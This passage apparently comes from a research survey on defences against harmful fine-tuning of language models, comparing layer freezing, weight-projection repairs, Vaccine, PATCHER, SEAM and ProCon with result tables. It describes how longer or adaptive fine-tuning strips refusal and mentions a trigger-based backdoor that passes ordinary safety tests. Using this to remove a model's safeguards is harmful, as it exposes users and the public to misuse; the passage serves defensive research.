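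| Before fine-tuning | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, Booster, LoX, DeepRefusal, HARC | Present at the start, but the attacker can train for as long as they like | Present at the start, and the provider can limit training |
| During fine-tuning | ProCon, RefusalGuard, preventative steering, CAFT, AsFT, SaLoRA, GuardSpace, CWAC, SafeGrad, SPARD, SBR, layer freezing | The attacker leaves it out | The provider enforces it |
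| After fine-tuning | Safe LoRA, SPLoRA, SafeMERGE, SPECTRA | The attacker skips it | The provider applies it before serving the model |

A provider that discovers a new attack can also change its constraint for the next customer, but a developer can't do that for weights that people have already downloaded.

### Freezing the layers where refusal can be restored

The most thorough test of a known constraint concerns layer freezing, which restricts weight changes to certain layers rather than certain directions. SPPFT is one such method. Lee and colleagues tested this approach on six aligned models in October 2026.

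After fine-tuning each model on 100 harmful examples, Lee and colleagues ran the hidden-state replacement test described earlier at each layer in turn. Refusal returned fairly abruptly at a certain depth. The transition layer is the earliest layer at which the replacement restored at least half as much refusal as it did at the last layer. They then froze all the layers up to about that depth and repeated the fine-tuning.

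The table shows results over three training runs. Before the attack, the models refused 91% to 100% of the harmful prompts. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusal after attack | Unsafe answers: no freeze / freeze | Transition layer: no freeze / freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 of 32 | 0–1% | 94–98% / 89–92% | 15 / 27–28 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 16 of 32 | 0–3% | 89–94% / 53–74% | 15 / 17 |
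| OLMo 2 7B | 17 of 32 | 0–2% | 84–94% / 49–72% | 15–18 / 18 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 21 of 40 | 0–1% | 89–95% / 23–63% | 19 / 22–23 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32 of 48 | 0% | 92–98% / 65–84% | 31 / 35–40 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 40 of 48 | 0–1% | 87–96% / 70–86% | 36–40 / 43 |

Freezing the layers did not preserve refusal in any of the models, and the transition moved above the frozen layers. Some of that movement was inevitable because frozen layers are identical in the original and damaged models, so swapping their hidden states changes nothing. The result on Llama is more informative, because the transition moved to about ten layers above the boundary instead of one. When Lee and colleagues froze only the first six layers, the transition stayed at layer 15.

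The attack was ordinary harmful training on whichever layers remained free, so an attacker who did not know about the freeze would have got the same result. With 28 of Llama's 32 layers frozen, the whole update was 55% as large as without a freeze, but the average change to each trainable matrix was 57% larger.

Freezing did make the answers less harmful. Across the six models, the share of answers that Llama Guard rated safe even though they contained no recognisable refusal rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning.

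Freezing the layers chosen by the original SPPFT method worked no better. On the four models for which its developers had published the layers to freeze, refusal after the attack was 0–19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere did about as well. Even with a single trainable layer, four of the six models in the main test refused at most 13% of harmful prompts. The two OLMo models refused far more, 66–73% for the smaller and 90–96% for the larger, but a customer would have only one layer to train for their task.

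### Why freezing helps with accidents but not intent

Layer freezing works much better when there is less harmful data. On Llama 3.1 8B, it preserved refusal with five or ten harmful examples but not with 25. Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples with ordinary instructions, for a total of 100. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model refused harmful prompts.

| Harmful share | No freeze | First 18 layers frozen | Last 18 layers frozen |
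|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

The model still learned the ordinary task with its first 18 layers frozen. Its average loss on held-out answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with 1.44 to 1.53 when no layers were frozen in the 5% run.

If a careless customer lets a few harmful examples into a small dataset, the model would therefore keep most of its refusals. But someone who wants to remove refusal can add more harmful examples until the freeze fails.

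The protection against accidents may also be narrower than the percentages suggest. Every mixture had 100 examples, so 5% meant only five harmful ones, and the results with purely harmful data suggest that the number of harmful examples matters more than their share. In a dataset of 10,000, 5% would be 500. Du and colleagues mixed 100 harmful examples into about 16,700, a share of 0.6%, and SPPFT still did worse than plain fine-tuning. They used another model and trained for longer, but their result suggests that a small share of harmful data isn't necessarily safe.

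How much the freeze can withstand also depends on the model. With 25 harmful examples, the refusal rate stayed at 95–98% on OLMo 2 7B but fell to 21–52% on Tulu 3 and 33–60% on Qwen2.5.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues also tested a repair that removes the two strongest directions from each weight update after fine-tuning. It restored refusal to between 76% and 100% on four models after a short attack on the attention matrices. On Llama 3.1 8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal after the short attack, but only 35% after an ordinary attack that ran longer and targeted more matrices. An attack designed to defeat the repair left refusal at zero.

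They propose five checks based on the failures of freezing and repair:

1. **Tell the attacker about the defence.** Freezing and the repair both looked promising until the attack changed, and then refusal fell to zero.
2. **Report the range over which it works.** A result with five harmful examples says little about 100.
3. **Test harmless prompts.** One repair restored 98% refusal of harmful prompts by making the model refuse most harmless ones as well.
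4. **Compare it with a matched control.** Shrinking an update to the same size restored as much refusal as the Safe LoRA-style projection did against both adaptive attacks.
5. **Give the defender a warning sign.** Lee and colleagues built a detector for updates that the repair would fail to fix, but it caught only 3 of 14 failures. Ten of the 11 it missed came from ordinary attacks.

The published tests of ProCon leave most of these questions open. Du and colleagues tried only one amount of harmful data, prepared it the same way for every method, and did not count refusals of harmless prompts.

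### How continued training wears down a defence

The simplest way to escalate an attack on an open-weight model is to train it for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examined 15 defences that a developer can apply before release. Twelve mainly use anchoring, which is meant to prevent the model from learning harmful behaviour. The other three, CTRAP, SEAM and SDD, use self-destruction, which lets the model learn harmful behaviour but is meant to make its general abilities collapse as it does.

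Zloczower and colleagues also group the defences by what they protect:

| What the defence protects | Examples | How more training could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe behaviour under limited changes to weights or hidden states | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, LoX | The changes exceed the limit |
| Hidden states with harmful information removed | RepNoise | The model relearns the information |
| Behaviour after a short simulated attack | Booster, TAR, CTRAP | The real attack continues beyond the simulated one |
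| A link between learning harm and losing ability | SEAM, SDD | The model learns harmful answers without losing its abilities |

In each case, the developer trains the protection into the weights but can't enforce it afterwards. Suppose a defence keeps the model safe as long as its weights stay within a distance of 2 from where they started. If each training step moves them by 0.01 in roughly the same direction, they could leave the safe region after about 200 steps.

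To test this, Zloczower and colleagues applied six of the defences to each of four models. They fine-tuned each defended model at three learning rates, for 72 runs in total, with each run making three passes over 9,000 harmful examples. A judge model scored the usefulness of the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

All 72 models were more harmful after the attack than before it. Harmfulness rose by 0.372 on average, with individual increases ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.528. With Vaccine, Llama 2's harmfulness rose from 0.013 to 0.393 at that learning rate, and its average accuracy on four general tests improved from 45.1% to 53.7%.

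The main exception was VAA, which trains the model to stay safe under changes to its weights, with extra emphasis on the safety examples it handles worst. On Zephyr 7B, its harmfulness never exceeded 0.069. However, the VAA model's accuracy was only 42.5% before the attack, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version, and the attack reduced it to 37.8% at the highest learning rate.

An attack can also damage the model so much that it is of little use to the attacker. On Qwen3 8B at the highest learning rate, for example, VAA's harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while accuracy dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%.

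It is less clear that the length of training defeated these defences. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass, at about the same stage as in the undefended model, so many of the defences may have done little to delay it under this attack. Each setting also had only one run, and all the harmful data came from one source.

### Training against stronger attacks

If short simulated attacks give too little protection, a developer can simulate longer ones. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* does this with a method called PATCHER, which repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data, records how the weights changed, and trains the model to keep refusing with that change added to its weights.

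The main test used full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5 1.5B on data that was 20% harmful. Attack success on AdvBench was 56.0% after ordinary safety training, 57.4% with Booster, 72.6% with Vaccine and 18.2% with PATCHER. Increasing the simulated attack from 50 steps to 300 helped a lot, but going beyond 300 added little.

PATCHER's advantage depended on the attacker's data. When the harmful examples came from a very different dataset, attack success was 71.4%, compared with 76.1% after ordinary safety training. A developer can prepare for a longer attack, but has to do so before the attacker chooses the data.

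*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces SEAM, which trains a model so that the gradients for harmful and harmless data point in opposite directions. Learning harmful answers should then damage the model's other abilities. In the paper's tests, models protected by most of the competing defences became much more harmful at higher learning rates, while the SEAM model's average score on general tests fell from about 51% to below 30%.

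Wang and colleagues ran several adaptive tests of SEAM. When the training data was 20% harmful, the harmfulness score was 9.5% with SEAM and 76.6% without it, and the model kept its general abilities. They left testing attacks designed to preserve those abilities for future work. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports that such attacks have since broken both SEAM and TAR. SEAM does not rely on a refusal direction, but its case shows that a developer's own adaptive tests aren't enough to establish that a defence will last.

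### Whether direction-based methods have faced an adaptive attacker

The methods that constrain fine-tuning along refusal or alignment directions seem not to have been tested against attacks tailored to them. Published tests mostly use ordinary harmful data, which makes up at most 20% of the fine-tuning data for AsFT and GuardSpace and 50% for CWAC. Lee and colleagues came closest when they tested a projection repair modelled on Safe LoRA against two adaptive attacks. It withstood both, but they had designed the attacks to defeat their other repair.

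Some methods that prepare the model in advance have had harder tests. Chua and colleagues found that ordinary harmful fine-tuning undid HARC within about 160 examples, so an attacker would not need to adapt. DeepRefusal was tested against an attacker who recomputed the refusal direction, but not against one who fine-tuned the model. *Fool's Gold* describes a defence that hides the refusal direction behind a decoy. Once the attacker adapted, the attack success rate returned to 65%.

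Nobody has published a serious attempt to break ProCon or GuardSpace. The lack of a known break is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than surviving an adaptive attack would be, though either method might survive one.

The layer-freezing results are a reason for caution, but those experiments didn't directly test a direction penalty. Freezing leaves some layers unconstrained, and harmful training can use them. ProCon penalises every layer, including the last, so an attack can't avoid the penalty just by moving to higher layers. But the penalty still leaves thousands of directions free in each layer. It is unclear whether harmful training can use those directions as easily as it used the unfrozen layers, and the answer may vary between models.

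Lu and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because some of the penalties that failed in their tests acted on hidden states. None of those penalties targeted a refusal direction, though, so the results don't show that an attacker can get around ProCon either.

SBR, Lu and colleagues' own method, has withstood a wider range of attacks. It kept the harmful score low for 50 epochs, while scores under competing defences rose above 30 within ten. They also tested a backdoor, in which a model behaves safely unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. With the trigger, the harmful score was 65.7 after plain fine-tuning, 67.2 with Vaccine and 4.7 with SBR. Without it, all the models scored 3.2 or less, so a provider's usual safety test would have missed the backdoor. But the attacker in these experiments did not tailor the data to SBR's anchors.

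Null-space methods have a similar gap. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) reports attack success of 1% to 7% in six settings, with no increase after harmful fine-tuning. These results apply when the threshold is strict enough to block every example in the harmful reference set. An attacker would have reason to look for harmful data unlike that set, where GuardSpace's guarantee is also weakest.

A fair test of a hosted defence would keep the constraint in place and give the attacker every choice that a real customer has. For ProCon, those choices would include the content and amount of data, and also the training length and learning rate if the service lets customers set them. The test would measure how much effort it takes to make refusal fail and whether the resulting model is still capable enough to be worth misusing.
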